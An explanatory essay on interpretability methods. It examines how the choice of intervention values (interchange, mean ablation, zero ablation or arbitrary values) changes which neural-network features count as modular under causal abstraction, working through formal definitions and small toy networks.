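# Which intervention values should define a feature: resampled, mean, zero or arbitrary activations

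## Defining a feature by what happens when it is changed

A neural network is a program that uses arithmetic to turn an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Most networks work in layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, from the previous layer's vector, starting with the input, and the last vector is the output. If a⁽⁰⁾ is the input and f⁽ˡ⁾ is the arithmetic of layer l, then a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each layer. Anyone who has the program can print all its activations, but these millions of numbers don't explain why a model refused a request or got a sum wrong. Interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations.

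Interpretability researchers try to split a model's computation into units they can name, such as one that represents the language of a text. They call a candidate unit a feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature broadly, as any subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) of the space of activation vectors, possibly after a change of coordinates. They leave it to experiments to determine whether the feature means anything.

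Many researchers define features by what happens when someone changes them, because observation alone can't establish what a feature does. Running the network on many texts shows when an activation is high, but two things can rise and fall together without either affecting the other. In *What Is a Mechanism?*, the philosopher Woodward (2002) uses the stock example of a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms because air pressure drives both. If a random number generator set the reading instead, the correlation would vanish. An activation that is high on French text could likewise be correlated with French without affecting what the network does. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to recover a concept from activations, can show that the information is present, but as Joshi and colleagues point out, it cannot show that the network uses it.

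### A network as a causal model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. A network fits this description because each activation is a variable whose range is the real numbers and whose mechanism is the arithmetic that produces it.

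A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant and leaves every other mechanism alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation do(x). Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates it with three equations, in which the u's stand for background factors:

z = f_Z(u_Z)
x = f_X(z, u_X)
y = f_Y(x, u_Y)

Here x might be a medical treatment, y the patient's response, and z something that affects how much treatment the patient gets. The intervention do(x₀) replaces the second equation with x = x₀. The value of z stays the same because it does not depend on x, and the third equation gives y from the new x. An intervention on a network works the same way. The experimenter runs the network up to some layer, overwrites one activation, and runs the remaining layers on the altered vector.

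Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab give the example of a small network that adds three numbers. The network might do this by adding the first two inputs to get an intermediate sum S, then adding the third input to S. On the input [1, 3, 5], this algorithm has S = 4 and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6], it has S = 9 and outputs 15. If the algorithm runs on [1, 3, 5] again with S changed from 4 to 9, the output should be 14, because the third input is still 5. To test whether a particular neuron holds S, a researcher copies that neuron's activation from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] and checks whether the network outputs 14. One match is only one piece of evidence, but if the network and the algorithm agree in this way on all inputs, the neuron plays the role of S.

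During the intervention, the network processes the base input, [1, 3, 5], and the replacement value comes from the source input, [4, 5, 6].

### Why the unit is often not a neuron

The adding example assumes that a single neuron holds the intermediate sum, but real networks seldom represent a quantity in just one neuron. Researchers have known since the 1980s that many neurons are polysemantic (each helps represent several concepts) and that one concept can be spread over many neurons.

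Geiger and colleagues build a tiny case. A network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two middle neurons do not store the bits themselves. They store the bits after a rotation by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output step undoes the rotation and checks whether the bits sum to 2. The two neurons together carry both bits, but neither neuron is a sensible place to intervene. For example, the input (1, 0) gives y₁ = 0.94 and y₂ = −0.34. If we try to switch the first bit off by setting y₁ to 0, undoing the rotation gives about 0.12 for the first bit and −0.32 for the second. The first bit is not quite off, and the second has moved when it should have stayed at 0.

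Changing the coordinate system solves the problem. If the experimenter rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, sets the first coordinate to 0, and rotates them forward again, the second bit stays the same. More generally, the experimenter uses an alignment map, an invertible function φ that turns the activation vector a into coordinates h = φ(a), then changes one coordinate of h and feeds φ⁻¹(h) back to the network. The map must be invertible so that it loses no information and every setting of the coordinates corresponds to exactly one activation vector.

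A rotation turns each feature into a direction in activation space, and according to the linear representation hypothesis, such directions are enough to analyse a network. Geiger and colleagues think it unwise to build that assumption into the theory. They cite "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks, which no linear map can extract, and allow any invertible map, not only rotations.

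### What modular means

There are infinitely many ways to change coordinates, so researchers need a standard for separating good features from bad ones. The usual standard is modularity. A feature is modular if a researcher can set it without disturbing the other features, and if setting it changes only the behaviour the researcher has assigned to it.

The first requirement is weaker than it looks. Geiger and colleagues express it through two properties of hard interventions. Interventions on different variables have the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. Flipping a bit, for example, lacks the second property, because flipping it twice restores the original value. But setting a coordinate to a constant always has both properties, whatever invertible map produced the coordinates. The tilted neurons y₁ and y₂ therefore meet the requirement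 too, since an experimenter can set either one without changing the other. Geiger and colleagues call any such set of variables "modular features", and treat whether a particular set is useful as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment.

The second requirement therefore has to rule out most of the wrong candidates. In concept erasure, for example, a researcher overwrites part of a network to remove a concept such as "dog". By Geiger and colleagues' criterion, the erasure succeeds if the network loses the behaviour tied to the concept, such as captioning pictures of dogs well, and its other behaviour does not change. If the network also started to miscaption cats, the erasure would fail. The tilted neurons fail in the same way, because setting y₁ changes both bits.

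Both requirements come from an older idea in the theory of causation, called modularity. Pearl calls a system of equations structural if each equation is autonomous, meaning that it stays the same when someone changes the form of the others. Otherwise, we could not infer anything about y from deleting the equation for x, because the equation for y might change as well. Woodward applies the same idea to machines, arguing that it should be possible in principle to change how one part behaves without changing how the others behave. If every change to one supposed part brings changes in another, he takes that as a sign that the machine has been divided into the wrong parts. *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 1999) uses modularity as the basis for defending a general principle that links causes to statistical independence.

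In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) disputed the claim that causal systems have to be modular. She thought it rested on a strong assumption, that each effect in a system can take any value in its range whatever values the other effects take. In her counterexample, a toaster's lever moves and pushes the toast rack open. The rack is fixed to the lever, so it can't be moved alone while the toaster is intact, but Cartwright thinks the lever still causes it to move. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) answered a later paper of hers by rebuilding their central argument, but they left much of the dispute about causation and manipulation unresolved.

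The parts of a neural network are easier to change separately than the parts of a toaster, because they aren't physically attached to each other. An experimenter can set any activation to any value, even if it closely tracks its neighbours in normal use. It is harder to establish whether the network's response to a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use has any bearing on how it normally works.

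Woodward had already faced a version of this question in his account of causal generalizations. The friction on a sliding block is proportional to the force pressing the block against the surface, but an enormous force would break this rule. He still counts the rule as causal because it only has to hold under some interventions. Anyone who accepts his account still has to specify which interventions those are.

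### The value set

For a feature of a network, the choice can go into the definition as a blank to fill in. Feature F is modular if, for every base input b and every value v in a value set V, setting F to v while the network runs on b has only the assigned effect. In symbols:

N(b; F ← v) = E(b, v) for every b and every v in V.

The left side is the network's output on b when F is held at v and the other features in its layer keep their values on b. The right side is the output expected under the researcher's hypothesis. In the adding network, E(b, v) is v plus the third number of b, so E([1, 3, 5], 9) = 9 + 5 = 14.

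Nothing in the idea of an intervention fixes V. A hard intervention can use any constant in the variable's range, and the Stanford AI Lab researchers remark that causal abstraction, their framework for comparing a network with a simpler algorithm, leaves the nature of the intervention "wide open", with different choices giving different methods. Four choices matter most:

- Interchange interventions use the values that F takes on source inputs, so V is the set of values that some real input produces.
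- Mean ablation uses one value, the average of F over a dataset.
- Zero ablation also uses one value, zero.
- Arbitrary interventions use any value at all, so that V is every real number, or every vector of the right length.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about a network's internals should state the class of interventions behind it, because researchers use "feature" with different classes in mind, which makes their results hard to compare. This is reasonable, since "F is modular" is incomplete until V is specified.

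The choice of V also affects what the researcher has to write down for E. An intermediate sum can be any number, so the adding hypothesis predicts what the network should do whether the sum is set to 9, −3.7 or a million. But if a feature stores true as 1 and false as 0, the hypothesized algorithm is defined only for those two values. If V includes 0.5 or 40, the researcher has to decide separately what the network should do there.

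### Realized values and realized states

Restricting V to values that real inputs produce only partly keeps the network in familiar states. A realized value is one that a feature has on at least one real input, and a realized state is a complete activation vector that at least one real input produces. Placing a realized value among another input's activations may not give a realized state.

Suppose a network reads a whole number and computes two features. F₁ is 1 if the number is divisible by 4 and 0 if not, and F₂ is 1 if the number is even and 0 if not. The features are correlated because every multiple of 4 is even. An odd number such as 7 gives the state (F₁, F₂) = (0, 0), 6 gives (0, 1), and 8 gives (1, 1), but no number gives (1, 0).

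If 7 is the base input and 8 is the source input, setting F₁ to its value on 8 gives (1, 0), the state of an odd number divisible by 4. Both entries are realized values, but the pair is not a realized state. With 6 as the base input, the same intervention gives (1, 1), which is a realized state. So whether an interchange intervention produces a realized state depends on the base input as well as on the value it sets.

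A network's behaviour on real inputs does not determine what it does at (1, 0). One network might output F₁ and another F₁ + 5F₁(1 − F₂). The two agree on every whole number, because the extra term is zero in all three realized states, but at (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 6. If the assigned effect of F₁ is that the output equals F₁, only the first network passes the interchange test.

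This problem doesn't arise in the adding network, because any intermediate sum can occur with any third number. The intervention created a state with S = 9 and a third input of 5, which the input [4, 5, 5] also produces. Correlated features can't be combined so freely. An experimenter could get a realized state by copying both F₁ and F₂ from the run on 8 into the run on 7, but the network would then just do what it does on 8, and the experiment would no longer test F₁ separately from F₂.

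## The value set in formal definitions of causal abstraction

Causal abstraction compares a network, the low-level model, with a simpler algorithm, the high-level model. Any formal definition needs a rule for which interventions on the two models have to match. That rule determines whether the network's behaviour at an unrealized state like (1, 0) counts against a feature. Since 2017, researchers have built the rule into several different parts of the definition.

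### A list of allowed interventions

The simplest option is to let the modeller list the allowed interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes a causal model as a set of equations, a probability distribution over background factors, and a set I of hard interventions. I can leave out most of the possible interventions. In the paper's example, a room has two light bulbs and a window. The variables B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is lit, and the room is light if either bulb is lit or daylight comes in. Someone who can remove the bulbs but can't reach the switch has four options: do nothing, set B₁ to 0, set B₂ to 0, or set both to 0. Setting B₁ to 1 is not in I, even though the equations determine what would happen.

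They call a high-level model an exact transformation of a low-level one if two functions link them. The function τ turns each low-level state into a high-level state, and ω pairs each allowed low-level intervention with an allowed high-level one. For every i in I,

τ(outcome of the low-level model under i) = outcome of the high-level model under ω(i).

An outcome here is a probability distribution over states, because the background factors vary. Every allowed high-level intervention must correspond to a low-level intervention. The function ω must also preserve the order of interventions. For example, removing both bulbs includes removing the first, so the counterpart of removing both must include the counterpart of removing the first. Otherwise, doing nothing to the low-level model could correspond to changing the high-level one.

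Some pairs of models fail this test. For example, doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but the total is the sum of two types, one harmful and one protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so "raise total cholesterol" is not an intervention with a definite result.

Whether a pair passes also depends on the intervention set I. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a linear model with many causes W₁, W₂, … and many effects Z₁, Z₂, … has an exact transformation into a model of two variables, the average cause and the average effect, as long as each cause has the same total influence on the effects. The proof assumes that experimenters set all the causes together or all the effects together. If they could set W₁ alone, the average cause would still vary with the other W's, and no intervention that holds the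 average constant would match. Rubenstein and colleagues note that all their examples would fail in this way with larger intervention sets, and conclude that modellers should choose the set carefully.

### Abstractions that hold only because of the list

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that this gives modellers too much freedom. Two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if only the empty intervention is allowed, the background factors in each model are fixed, and τ maps every state of one model to the single state that the other reaches. If the list of allowed interventions is short, the high-level model can behave in any way in situations that those interventions never produce.

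They first tried requiring the match to hold for every probability distribution over the background factors, which they call a uniform transformation. This rules out the unrelated pair, but not the following one. Both models have two bits, X₁ and X₂. In the copying model, X₂ always equals X₁. In the independent model, background factors set each bit separately. Suppose the list for the copying model contains only interventions on X₁, and the list for the independent model contains only interventions that set both bits to the same value. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ in one and has no effect on it in the other. An experimenter could tell them apart by setting X₁ alone in the independent model and seeing that X₂ doesn't change, but the list for that model excludes this intervention.

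Another example adds a switch to an existing model. The model works as before when the switch is on, but every equation is arbitrary when it is off. If τ maps every state of the original model to one where the switch is on, the enlarged model still counts as a uniform transformation of the original. A researcher could similarly give a feature of a network an extra value that the network never reaches, and choose that value's effects arbitrarily.

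Beckers and Halpern made two changes. They required τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state corresponds to some low-level state, which rules out the switch. They also stopped modellers from choosing ω and computed it from τ instead:

ω(X ← x) = (Y ← y) exactly when τ turns the set of all low-level states with X = x into the set of all high-level states with Y = y.

If no Y and y satisfy this, the low-level intervention has no high-level counterpart and is excluded. In the two-bit example, τ leaves states unchanged, so ω must pair the low-level intervention "set X₁ to 0" with the same intervention in the high-level model and can no longer pair it with "set both bits to 0". The high-level model is a τ-abstraction if τ is surjective, ω maps the low-level list of interventions exactly onto the high-level list, and some surjective map from low-level to high-level background settings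 makes the two models' outcomes match under every listed intervention. Modellers can still remove interventions from the low-level list, but τ determines the high-level counterpart of each one that remains.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

A strong τ-abstraction leaves no choice about which interventions to include. Its low-level list contains every intervention that ω maps to a high-level one, and the resulting high-level list must contain every possible high-level intervention. A constructive abstraction is a strong τ-abstraction that also divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and one for the leftovers. τ computes each high-level variable's value from its group alone.

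For a network, this makes V as large as possible. Suppose the neuron from the previous section stores true as 1 and false as 0. A constructive abstraction has to assign a truth value to every number in the neuron's range, including 0.5 and 40. If it counts 40 as true, then setting the neuron to 40 is an allowed intervention, and the network has to respond just as the algorithm does when the variable is true. This is a strong requirement, because the neuron never goes above 1 in normal use.

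Beckers and Halpern knew that the strong version could be too strict. In one of their examples, the low-level model has an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level model has only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Because v and h can take any value, setting the mass alone still leaves every pair of energies possible, so ω maps it to the empty intervention. But changing the mass of an object with v = 1 and h = 1 changes both energies. The energies are therefore not a strong abstraction, even though they describe the object well. They do form a τ-abstraction if the list contains only the empty intervention and interventions that set v, h and m together. Beckers and Halpern used this shorter list to admit the energies, although they had objected to lists that let bad abstractions pass.

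Another of their examples resembles the correlated features F₁ and F₂. A grid of 100 × 100 pixels has two high-level variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. No intervention on the pixels sets one count and leaves the other completely free, and the model only supports setting both at once. This constraint follows from how the counts are defined, whereas F₁ and F₂ are correlated only because of the inputs, and an experimenter can put a network in the state (1, 0) at any time. This reason for excluding unusual combinations therefore doesn't apply to F₁ and F₂.

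Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps with minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) has since given examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the definitions to neural networks and kept the list of admissible interventions explicit, treating a causal model as a pair (M, I), where M is the model and I is that list.

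### Modular features and every possible value

Geiger and colleagues' theory handles the value set differently in its definition of a feature and in its account of how a feature matches an algorithm. The definition of a feature builds on the two properties of hard interventions from the previous section. If x ∘ y means setting X to x and then Y to y, the properties are

x ∘ y = y ∘ x, if X and Y are different variables (commutativity)
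x ∘ y = y, if X and Y are the same variable (left-annihilativity).

An intervention algebra is any set of operations that combine the way hard interventions do. The operations can overwrite just part of a variable. Geiger and colleagues give the example of overwriting one decimal digit of an integer. Setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 and the units digit to 0 gives 390 in either order. The digits act as separate variables, even though the model stores only one number.

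A bijective translation redescribes a model with new variables. It uses an invertible function τ from the old states to the new ones, and the mechanisms of the new model are

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*))).

The new mechanisms translate the new state back into the old variables, run the old mechanisms, and translate the result forward. Each hard intervention on the new variables then corresponds to an operation on the old ones that changes coordinates, overwrites values, and changes coordinates back, as in the previous section. Geiger and colleagues define modular features as any set of variables that form an intervention algebra and are accessible through a bijective translation.

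The construction defines one such operation for each constant in the new variables' ranges. If a coordinate can be any real number, then V is the set of all real numbers, including any that no input produces.

As the previous section noted, coordinates from any invertible function have both properties, because τ and τ⁻¹ cancel between one operation and the next. By this definition, a₁ + a₂³ is a modular feature, although nobody would propose it as a concept. It is the first coordinate of the invertible function that turns a pair of activations (a₁, a₂) into (a₁ + a₂³, a₂). The activations (1, 2) have coordinates (9, 2). Setting the first coordinate to 0 gives the activations (−8, 2), and then setting the second to 0 gives (0, 0). In the opposite order, the activations become (9, 0) and then (0, 0).

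The match with an algorithm therefore has to separate the useful features from the useless ones.

### An alignment that covers only realized values

Geiger and colleagues call this match an alignment. It assigns each variable of the algorithm a group of network variables, possibly after a translation, and a function π that maps the group's values to values of the algorithm's variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction if the exact-transformation equation holds for every intervention that sets whole groups to values for which π is defined.

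This is close to Beckers and Halpern's definition, except for a difference, given in a footnote, that changes the value set. Beckers and Halpern require π to be total, meaning it has a result for every possible activation, while Geiger and colleagues allow it to be partial. π can then assign no meaning to an activation of 40 in the truth-value neuron, in which case the test no longer includes setting the neuron to 40.

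They use this freedom fully in a remark on how to build an alignment in practice. The researcher runs each input through both the network and the algorithm. If the group of neurons takes the value z and the algorithm's variable takes the value y, then π(z) = y. If no input produces z, then π(z) is undefined. If two inputs give the same z but different values of y, the abstraction fails for that grouping. In the adding network, for example, a neuron with the activation 4 on both [1, 3, 5] and [2, 5, 1] can't represent the sum of the first two numbers, which is 4 in one case and 7 in the other. If no inputs conflict in this way, V is the set of values that the inputs produce, and interchange interventions are the only interventions on the inner groups that have meaning for the algorithm.

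Geiger and colleagues work through a small example called hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the answer is true if the shapes match in both the first pair and the second pair, or in neither. The algorithm computes Y₁, whether the first two shapes are the same, then Y₂, whether the last two are, and then whether Y₁ equals Y₂. They built a network by hand to do this. It represents each shape as two numbers, and four neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to Y₁ and four others to Y₂.

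With three choices for each of four shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. An interchange intervention that fixes either Y₁ or Y₂ uses a base and a source, so there are 81² = 6,561 combinations. Fixing both variables from separate sources uses a base and two sources, so there are 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

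The test is less demanding than it sounds, because none of the half-million interventions puts the hidden layer in a state that no ordinary input produces. The four neurons for Y₁ depend only on the first two shapes, so they take at most nine different values in a four-dimensional space, and π is undefined everywhere else. The neurons for Y₂ depend only on the last two shapes. If an experimenter copies the Y₁ neurons from a source into a base, the hidden layer is in exactly the state it would have on an ordinary input made of the source's first pair and the base's last pair. The network passes because it gets all 81 inputs right and its wiring keeps the two pairs separate.

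In other networks, no input produces certain combinations of values. The function π covers one group at a time, so this alignment also counts those combinations, such as (1, 0) in the divisibility network.

### Ablation as a yes-or-no variable

Mean and zero ablation don't fit this scheme, because the value they insert often has no counterpart in the algorithm. The average of the truth-value neuron might be 0.6, which is not a truth value. Geiger and colleagues therefore pair ablation with a much smaller high-level model. It has an input X, an output Y, and a binary variable Z for whether the experimenter has erased the concept. In the earlier example of erasing "dog", the mechanism for Y is

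Y = a bad caption, if Z = 1 and the picture shows a dog
Y = the network's normal caption, otherwise.

The function τ maps the network's state to Z, which is 0 if the ablated component has the value that the input would normally give it and 1 otherwise. The function ω covers only changes of input and the ablation. V contains only the ablation value, and the high-level model has no variable for the concept or its possible values. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an ablation study can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. If zeroing a neuron in the adding network makes its answers wrong, the neuron might hold the sum of the first two numbers, but it could just as well hold only the first number.

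Taken literally, the rule for Z sets Z incorrectly when the component already has the ablation value. For example, a neuron for dogs may well be exactly 0 on a picture of a car. Zero ablation then changes nothing, so τ gives Z = 0, but ω requires Z = 1. The exact-transformation equation fails on that picture, even though the erasure had the correct effect. A researcher could avoid this by excluding such inputs or by recording separately whether the ablation took place.

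Geiger and colleagues use the same three variables for some methods that insert realized values. In causal scrubbing, for example, researchers replace activations throughout the network with activations from randomly drawn inputs, some of which have to agree with the original input on a variable of the algorithm. The researchers use the algorithm to help choose the inputs, but they don't intervene on it. So although causal scrubbing inserts real activations, it doesn't test what each one means, because it never compares the effect of a particular value in the network with the effect of a particular value in the algorithm.

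### Weighing interventions instead of listing them

All the definitions so far give a yes or a no, and a single bad intervention is enough for a no. Trained networks seldom match an algorithm that well. Geiger and colleagues therefore define an approximate transformation, which gives a score. It needs a function Sim that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution P over the interventions that ω covers, and a statistic S, such as the average, that turns the comparisons into one number:

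score = S over i drawn from P of Sim(τ(network under i), algorithm under ω(i)).

Interchange intervention accuracy is the case in which Sim is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and S is the average. If the base and source inputs are always the same under P, the intervention changes nothing, and the score is ordinary input-output accuracy.

One of their examples shows how much the error depends on P and S. The low-level model adds two whole numbers. The high-level model adds only multiples of ten, so τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 and 25, the low-level sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the high-level model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and 0 otherwise. The average error over all 100 pairs, weighted equally, is 4.5.

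*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest error over the low-level interventions, here 10, instead of the average. If P contained only numbers that end in 0 to 4, both the largest and the average error would be 0. The same two models therefore look like a perfect match or a poor one depending on which interventions the researcher expects.

A maximum depends only on which interventions are included, not on their probabilities, so the choice of value set matters just as it did before. With an average, a feature can go badly wrong on a rare value and still score well. An average also requires a probability distribution, and none is uniform over all the real numbers, so a researcher who wants to average over arbitrary values has to decide which ones to try most often. Geiger and colleagues leave these choices to the application. They suggest that, for safety reasons, some kinds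 of input may need a perfectly faithful interpretation, while for others it matters less.

### Input-restricted abstraction

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, build a restricted value set into the definition. They start from what they call a distributed abstraction, in which the algorithm is a strong τ-abstraction of the network and τ is a distributed abstraction map. Such a map applies an invertible alignment map φ to each layer and sorts the resulting coordinates into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, with some coordinates left unused. Each group determines the value of its variable. The network and the algorithm share the same inputs, and the network's output is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

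Because the set of all possible interventions can be hard to analyse, they cut it down. An intervention is input-restricted if the value it inserts comes from running the model on an input, possibly with other input-restricted interventions in place. If F(x′) is the value of feature F on the input x′, the inserted value c can be

c = F(x′), or c = F(x′; D ← D(x″)), and so on,

where the second form is the value of F on x′ when an earlier feature D has the value it takes on x″. The same rule applies to interventions on the algorithm. Their definitions are then:

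- An algorithm is an *input-restricted τ-abstraction* of a network if it meets the conditions for a strong τ-abstraction with both intervention sets limited to input-restricted interventions.
- It is an *input-restricted distributed abstraction* if there is a τ for which it is an input-restricted τ-abstraction and τ is a distributed abstraction map.
- It is an *input-restricted 𝒱-abstraction* if φ also belongs to a chosen family of functions 𝒱, which has nothing to do with the value set V. When the family is the linear maps, they call it an *input-restricted linear abstraction*.

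According to Sutter and colleagues, machine-learning practitioners typically use the input-restricted distributed version. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks for a linear one.

The words "and so on" make this value set slightly larger than the set of realized values. Suppose the divisibility network has a later feature K that computes the earlier formula F₁ + 5F₁(1 − F₂). Copying F₁ from the run on 8 into the run on 7 makes K equal to 6. No input gives K that value, so Geiger and colleagues' alignment assigns it no meaning. Sutter and colleagues' definition includes it because it comes from a run with an input-restricted intervention.

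The restriction makes the definition easier to satisfy. Every distributed abstraction is also an input-restricted one, but a network can pass the input-restricted test and behave quite differently from the algorithm at values that no such run produces. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some alignment map matches the two. Their theorem is about the input-restricted version, so it doesn't show that the unrestricted definition is just as easy to satisfy.

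## How the choice of values changes which features count as modular

A feature that is modular for a set of values V is also modular for every subset of V, since a subset adds no new values at which the feature could fail. The set of all real numbers includes the values used in interchange interventions, mean ablation and zero ablation, so a feature that is modular for arbitrary values is also modular under all three.

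This ordering holds for the yes-or-no definition but not for averages. A feature that responds correctly to 99 of 100 values scores 99 percent when a researcher averages over all of them, but 0 percent when the researcher tries only the value it gets wrong.

Passing one of the interchange, mean and zero tests usually doesn't guarantee passing another. Suppose a feature F is 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half. Interchange interventions set it to 1 or 3, mean ablation sets it to 2, and zero ablation sets it to 0. No two tests use the same value, so F could pass one and fail another.

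There is an exception when the constant is a value the feature takes on some input. If F is 0 on some input, zero ablation only makes changes that some interchange interventions also make, so F can't pass the interchange test and fail the zero test. But this requires the two tests to produce the same complete activation vectors, which they don't always do. A feature made of two numbers might be (0, 1) on some inputs and (1, 0) on others. Each number is sometimes 0, but zero ablation gives (0, 0), which no interchange of the whole pair produces. Researchers also often copy activations only between matched inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a version of resample ablation in which each input gets its replacement from one partner. An input then receives a 0 only if its partner's value is 0, while zero ablation gives every input a 0.

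Which ablation does more damage also varies between studies. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation did less damage than mean ablation in image networks, while *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that it did more in a language model.

### Three small networks

Three made-up networks show how the verdicts come apart. Each has a layer with two features, F and B, and two outputs:

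y₁ = F
y₂ = B + side term

The researcher hypothesizes that F controls y₁ and nothing else. F passes a test if setting it to v makes y₁ equal v and leaves y₂ as it was on the base input. The y₁ condition is always met, so whether F passes depends only on the side term. The side terms use ReLU, a standard neural network function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

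- **Low-value network:** F is 1 or 3, and either value can occur with any value of B. The side term is 5·ReLU(1 − F).
- **Gap network:** F is 0 or 4, again with any value of B. The side term is 5·ReLU(1 − |F − 2|).
- **Correlated network:** Only two states occur, F = 0 with B = 3 and F = 2 with B = 1. The side term is 5·ReLU(F + B − 3).

In each network, F takes its two values equally often. The side term is 0 on every real input, so nobody could discover it by running the network normally.

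In the low-value network, the side term is 0 whenever F is at least 1. Interchange interventions set F to 1 or 3 and mean ablation sets it to 2, so neither changes y₂. Zero ablation sets F to 0, which makes 1 − F equal to 1 and raises y₂ by 5.

The gap network's side term peaks at F = 2 and is 0 when F is at most 1 or at least 3. On real inputs, F only takes the values 0 and 4, where the side term is 0, so F passes the interchange and zero tests. Mean ablation sets F to 2, and y₂ rises by 5.

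In the correlated network, zero ablation leaves the state (0, 3) unchanged and changes (2, 1) to (0, 1), where F + B − 3 is −2. The side term therefore stays at 0, and F passes. Mean ablation changes (0, 3) to (1, 3), which raises y₂ from 3 to 8. An interchange intervention changes (0, 3) to (2, 3), which raises y₂ from 3 to 13.

All three features fail if any value is allowed. Setting F to −1 in the low-value network adds 10 to y₂, setting it to 2 in the gap network adds 5, and setting it to 10 on the base (0, 3) in the correlated network adds 50. The table gives the values each test inserts and the largest error in y₂.

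| Network | Interchange | Mean | Zero | Any value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value | 1 or 3: passes | 2: passes | 0: fails (+5) | fails |
| Gap | 0 or 4: passes | 2: fails (+5) | 0: passes | fails |
| Correlated | 0 or 2: fails (+10) | 1: fails (+5) | 0: passes | fails |

No feature in the table passes the mean test and fails the interchange test, but a small change to the correlated network produces one. If the network's side term is 5·ReLU(F + B − 4), mean ablation gives at worst the state (1, 3), where the side term is 0. In the interchange state (2, 3), the side term still adds 5. So none of the three tests implies any of the others.

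The correlated network passes the zero test partly by luck, because its side term switches on when F + B is too high, and zero ablation can only lower F. With the mirror-image side term, 5·ReLU(3 − F − B), zero ablation turns (2, 1) into (0, 1), and the side term adds 10. F fails the interchange test in both versions, because interchange interventions produce both combinations that never occur naturally.

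The result of mean ablation also depends on how common each value is. If F is 4 on only a tenth of inputs in the gap network, its mean is 0.4, which is outside the bump, so F passes. F fails only when it is 4 on more than a quarter but less than three quarters of inputs. A researcher could therefore reverse the result by choosing a different dataset, even if the network and the set of realized values stay the same.

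*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a formula for where a constant falls relative to a unit's two natural values. Call the values a and a′, with midpoint m. Setting the unit to v then amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 corresponds to the value a, −1 to a′, and 0 to their midpoint. In the low-value network, where a = 1 and a′ = 3, zero ablation has a dose of 2, twice as far from the midpoint as either natural value. In the gap network, where a = 0 and a′ = 4, its dose is 1, so it inserts a natural value. Zero is therefore a neutral setting only when the midpoint is zero. But we can't predict the verdict from the dose alone, because the mean has a dose of 0 in both networks and only the gap network has a side term there.

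These side terms are artificial, but ordinary components can also make an extreme setting of one feature disturb others. Normalization, for example, can do this because it rescales a whole activation vector. If the aim is to describe how a network handles real inputs, it seems too strict to count F as non-modular in the low-value and gap networks, because neither real inputs nor swaps between them activate the side term. The correlated network is harder to judge, because there the interchange intervention itself creates the unnatural state.

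### Features that never vary separately

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates between realized states always gives another realized state if and only if every combination of the coordinates' realized values occurs. If every combination occurs, any swap gives a realized state. Conversely, if every swap gives a realized state, then every combination must occur, because we can build it by starting from a realized state with the right first coordinate and copying in the other coordinates one at a time from states that have them. The low-value and gap networks meet this condition, but the correlated network doesn't, because only two of its four combinations occur.

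Forbidding any intervention that produces an unrealized state removes the failures in the correlated network, but it also leaves no way to change F alone. When B is 3, the only realized state has F = 0, and when B is 1, the only one has F = 2. So y₂ never changes, and F passes vacuously.

F would still pass if the side term were a thousand times larger. It would even pass in a network where F has no effect and the output layer computes y₁ as 3 − B. On real inputs F always equals 3 − B, so the outputs are the same, and the only allowed interventions set F to the value it already has. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that F controls y₁.

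Partial correlation causes a milder version of the problem. In the divisibility example, where F₁ marks multiples of 4 and F₂ marks even numbers, F₁ can change alone only on even base inputs. The restricted test therefore can't measure F₁'s effect on odd ones.

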